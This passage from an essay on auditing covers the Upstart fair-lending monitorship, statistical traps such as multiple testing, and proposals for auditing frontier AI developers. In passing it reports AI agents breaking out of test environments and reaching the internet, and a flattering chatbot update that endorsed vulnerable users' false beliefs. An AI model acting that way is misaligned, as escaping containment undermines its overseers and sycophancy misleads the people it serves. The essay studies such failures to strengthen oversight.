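| Lenders' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right. The monitor knew they were not, because the model predicted more defaults than happened. The monitor also found that Model 2 was about as good as the existing model at predicting defaults alone.

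The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart use the same method to search for alternatives whenever it updated its model.

### One loss of accuracy, measured two ways

Under the disparate impact test that applied at the time, a lender might have to adopt a less discriminatory model if that model met the lender's business needs reasonably well. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on when a slightly less accurate model met those needs.

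Both measured accuracy by splitting the loan records into parts and testing the model on each part after training it only on the others. An invented example shows how they could reach opposite conclusions from the same errors.

| Part tested | Existing model's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | 4 |
| 2 | 110 | 116 | 6 |
| 3 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| 4 | 120 | 125 | 5 |
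| 5 | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Average | 100 | 105 | 5 |

The monitor starts with the existing model, whose average error is uncertain because the error varies a good deal from part to part. The standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically change with different data, is about 7. The monitor would accept any fairer model with an average error of up to 107, so this one passes.

Upstart's method uses the last column. The fairer model is worse in every part by nearly the same amount, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the model fails under this method.

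Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether the fairer model is less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the loss is big enough to matter, which is the question the monitor was trying to answer. The monitor argued that when Upstart releases a model, the company accepts that the error may turn out somewhat higher than the average.

However, the monitor's range is an awkward measure of what matters to a lender, because it narrows as the number of tests grows. The range for Upstart's model was 10 points with five parts and would have been about 5 points with fifteen, yet a five-point loss of accuracy would cost investors the same in both cases. A limit in dollars or defaults would have been easier to defend, though someone would still have had to choose it.

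Upstart argued that it could not accept less accurate predictions because it depended on money from lenders and investors. The monitor, Relman Colfax, replied in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that fairer models are often slightly less accurate because developers optimize the original model for accuracy. A lender that insists on equal accuracy will therefore rarely adopt a fairer model, however carefully it searches for one. The monitor acknowledged that a court might agree with Upstart, but no court had the chance to decide.

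### Why access was not enough

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. But it also tested fairness in a different way, by checking whether the model overestimated a group's risk of default. A model can predict every group's defaults correctly and still approve fewer Black applicants if, for example, they have less savings on average. The monitor would look for a way to reduce that gap, but Upstart's test would show no error to correct.

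This difference affected how Upstart planned to use a new technique it had developed for finding fairer models. It intended to use the technique to reduce an approval gap only if the ratio fell below 0.80. Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce the gaps, but the monitor did not validate this claim, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI*.

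With more data, the monitor could have measured the approval gap and the lost profit more precisely, but it still could not have determined how much profit a lender should give up to reduce the gap. The monitorship failed because nobody had the authority to set that amount, even though it had started with possible victims, a suspected cause and a legal duty. An auditor of a frontier model may have to start without any of those three.

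### The letter Upstart gave up

In 2017 and 2020, Upstart also received "no-action letters" from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that protected it from federal lending discrimination charges over its model while they were in force. In return, the CFPB required Upstart to report significant changes in advance, test the model for uneven effects and research less discriminatory alternatives.

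In April 2022, Upstart told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to shorten the term of its no-action letter so it could respond quickly to changes in the market, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and ended it in June.

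Upstart evidently valued speed more than legal protection. The CFPB could still investigate the company, but it lost the right to see changes before they took effect. Upstart wanted to change its model faster than either the CFPB or the monitor could review it. Auditors of frontier models will have the same problem, because developers often change a model's instructions, filters and tools as well as the model itself.

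### How a search produces false alarms

An open-ended audit can also produce false positives, whether or not the company cooperates. The more places an auditor looks for a harm, the more likely she is to mistake a chance result for one.

Suppose an auditor has 40,000 conversations in which a chatbot gave medical advice, and doctors have marked the errors. She compares error rates by 20 characteristics, such as the user's age, the user's language and the time of day, but none of them actually affects the error rate. She uses the common 5% threshold, so each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, in which a difference due to luck counts as significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

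Suppose the false alarm concerns people who write at night. If the auditor checks it against the same 40,000 conversations, she will find it again, because the chance pattern is still in the data.

She can avoid this by setting aside half of the conversations at random before she begins. She explores the first half however she likes, then writes down one hypothesis, including the comparison group and the threshold, and tests it once on the other half. A pattern that appeared only by luck in the first half has a 5% chance of passing this test, so the chance of a false finding falls from 64% to about 3%.

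| Harmless characteristics tested | Chance of at least one false alarm | Chance that a false alarm also passes one test on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5.0% |

All of one person's conversations must go into the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first. Splitting the data also leaves less for each step, so the auditor may miss a small but real harm. With a frontier model, she can often make up for this by running the model again to produce new data. A lender's auditor can't do this because she can't repeat what happened to past borrowers.

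The Upstart monitor, Relman Colfax, faced this problem when it tested how well a fairer model would work on later loans. It trained two models on loans from before December 2018, then tested them on loans from early 2019. The fairer model had been 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period, but was only 0.4 points worse on the later ones. However, the monitor acknowledged that it had chosen which inputs to leave out using data up to early 2021, so the fairer model had benefited from information about the loans it was tested on. The monitor interpreted the result with caution, and explained that choosing the inputs using only the older data would have severely limited the test.

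The approval gap itself is much less likely to be a false alarm, because the monitor first found it in applications from early 2021 and it appeared again in data from the third quarter of that year and the first quarter of 2022.

### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

An auditor can also be too reassured by a test that finds nothing. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are random and independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

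(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model fails in 0.1% of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For any large number of trials without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials. If a service handles a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day.

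Some serious failures are much rarer than that. Anthropic's break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 test runs. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have about an 88% chance of including none, and an auditor would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. She might have done better by not sampling at random, since all six of Anthropic's cases involved the same partner's test environment.

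The limit also applies only to the behavior and conditions the auditor tested. After 3,000 short conversations about cooking, she knows very little about how the model treats a person who has been describing a delusion to it for three hours.

### What an open-ended audit needs

The auditor first needs records that the company kept before anyone knew which ones would matter. Anthropic could not have discovered its break-ins if it had deleted the logs of its old test runs. The auditor also needs old model versions. OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable update to GPT-4o within days, and an auditor would need a copy of that version to examine how it treated vulnerable users. Storing everyone's conversations indefinitely would create a privacy problem, so a company might keep a random sample, along with any conversations linked to a complaint.

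An auditor also needs to do more than type prompts. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings, modify it, and see information about how the developer trained and deployed it. Many researchers now hold this view, but at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). An auditor needs training records to find out why a chatbot flatters people, and a version of the model without safeguards to see what would happen if the safeguards failed.

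Incident reports help an auditor decide where to look, especially reports of events that staff considered minor. If she had known in June 2026 that OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet, she would have had an obvious place to start.

The auditor's questions will change as the audit goes on, so she should keep a dated record of each change and her reason for it. The record might look like this for an audit that began with a complaint about one distressed user.

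| Question | Reason for it | Records used |
|---|---|---|
| Do heavy users show more signs of distress? | The original complaint | First half |
| Does the chatbot agree with people more as conversations get longer? | Many distressed users had very long conversations | First half |
| After 100 messages, does it endorse false beliefs more often than in the first 20? | Final hypothesis, with a written definition of "endorse" | Second half, once |

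This record shows how many questions the auditor tried before she found something. It also shows why the final theory differs from the opening one, which agencies usually leave unexplained. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write down their tests and success criteria before they see results, but to stay free to change the scope when new problems appear. The auditor can do both if she changes the scope only while exploring and settles on the test before she opens the second half.

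Finally, the auditor needs a rule for when to stop. If she checks the results after each new batch of data and stops as soon as they are significant at the 5% level, five checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. So she should decide in advance how much data the final test will use. For the exploratory part, she and the company could agree on a budget, or end the search after, say, ten new leads in a row have turned up nothing. Her report should list what she did not examine.

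### Proposals for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues make one of the most detailed proposals for auditing frontier developers. They want independent experts with access to confidential information to check companies' safety claims and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But they define four levels of assurance and acknowledge that a basic audit can establish little.

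| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an outside connection, some internal documents, key staff | Secret models, deliberate concealment, practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Parts of the model's internals, logs, incident records, staff from several departments | Problems in areas she did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
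| 3 | Several years | All models, training data, relevant internal messages | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at level 1. In January 2026 they recommended level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the two highest levels not yet achievable.

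Their most useful recommendation for cases like the summer's break-ins is to audit the whole company. Besides its main product, a developer has research prototypes, internal tools and special versions for particular customers. An auditor who examines only the main product may describe it accurately and still give a misleading picture of the company. Even an excellent audit of ChatGPT could have missed the prototype that OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face incident.

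Actual assessments have been much more limited. Brundage and colleagues found that most were one-off tests of a model's abilities, under confidential contracts that companies could heavily influence. Some companies did not name their evaluators. Tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems that developers fixed before release, though. METR and Redwood Research came closer to an open-ended audit when they investigated the Hugging Face incident, because they started with an event and had to work out what had gone wrong.

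These proposals would not give auditors the powers of an agency. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion and state it in her report, as financial auditors do. That would put pressure on a company whose customers or insurers insist on a clean report, but less on a company that doesn't need one.

### What companies could object to

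Audits are expensive, and the estimates above do not include the time of the company's own engineers. The largest developers can easily afford a level 2 audit, but a small one may not be able to. If audits are voluntary, careful companies pay for them while careless ones save the money, which is a good argument for requiring audits of all the most advanced developers. The expense is also a good argument for reserving the most expensive levels for the most dangerous systems.

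Companies also have secrets to protect, since a rival could use details of how a developer trains its models, and a thief with a copy of a model could run it without safeguards. But an auditor can work on the company's premises or devices without taking a copy away, as advisers do when one company is about to buy another. Some technology also lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

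The Upstart monitor reported that the safeguards for confidential data made testing much slower than a regulator's private review would have been. Because the monitor could not publish Upstart's results, outsiders cannot check the monitor's conclusions. Auditors of frontier models could reduce this second problem by sending the full report to a regulator and publishing only a summary. But a company may share less with an auditor if it expects an agency to demand the auditor's files, as the FTC reportedly plans to do with METR.

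A company might complain, as Morton Salt did, that an audit without a defined harm is a fishing expedition. Anyone who searches a large organization for long enough will find something embarrassing. The objection is serious if the auditor reports whatever looks worst, but much weaker if she has to reserve data for a final test, disclose every question she tried and stop at an agreed point. The EU's Court of Justice expected the Commission to become more specific as its cement investigation went on, and a company could reasonably ask the same of an auditor.

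The hardest problem is that companies may stop writing things down. Meta's own research became evidence against it, and a lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to study such questions. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because research that was never done or written down leaves no record. Legal risk does not always have this effect, since Meta continued to produce research that was damaging to it after the states announced their investigation.

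Regulators can discourage companies from staying silent about problems by requiring certain records and treating missing ones as a failure, as the FTC did with Rite Aid's missing tests. They could also be more lenient with a company that finds a problem, reports it and fixes it. Automatic logs help too, because they don't depend on employees being willing to write down their worries. None of these measures would force a company to investigate a question it would rather avoid, which is one reason to let outsiders choose some of the questions.

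### The case for fixed standards first

Some of these difficulties would disappear if governments set standards before auditors began. A company would know what it had to achieve, and an auditor could compare it with its competitors and cheaply repeat the same tests after each update. If the company failed, it could not complain that the auditor had invented the requirement after seeing the results.

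The Upstart case supports this view. In its final report, Relman Colfax asked regulators to explain when a fairer model is accurate enough that a lender should adopt it. If the CFPB had published a limit in 2020, the parties would have had little to argue about. Brundage and colleagues also say that auditing requires meaningful standards, but they found few in existing laws. Those laws mostly require companies to have some kind of safety policy.

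The people who write a standard have to know which harms to include. A list of chatbot harms written in early 2023 would probably have included false statements about real people and leaked data, because regulators had noticed those problems, but it might well have left out sycophancy. Developers can also train a model to pass a known test without making it safer in other situations. And a standard may not last. The CFPB's rules stopped recognizing disparate impact in lending in July 2026, so a limit from 2020 would not bind Upstart under those rules today.

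The argument for fixed standards is strongest when an audit can lead to a penalty. A company should not lose its right to sell a model because an auditor discovered a new kind of harm and decided herself how much of it was acceptable. But that is no reason to postpone open-ended audits meant to find out what the standards should cover. If an auditor found in 2027 that a chatbot endorsed more delusions in long conversations, a regulator could turn her final test into a requirement for 2028. In the meantime, the regulator could penalize a company that hid its records or ignored a serious danger that its own staff had reported.
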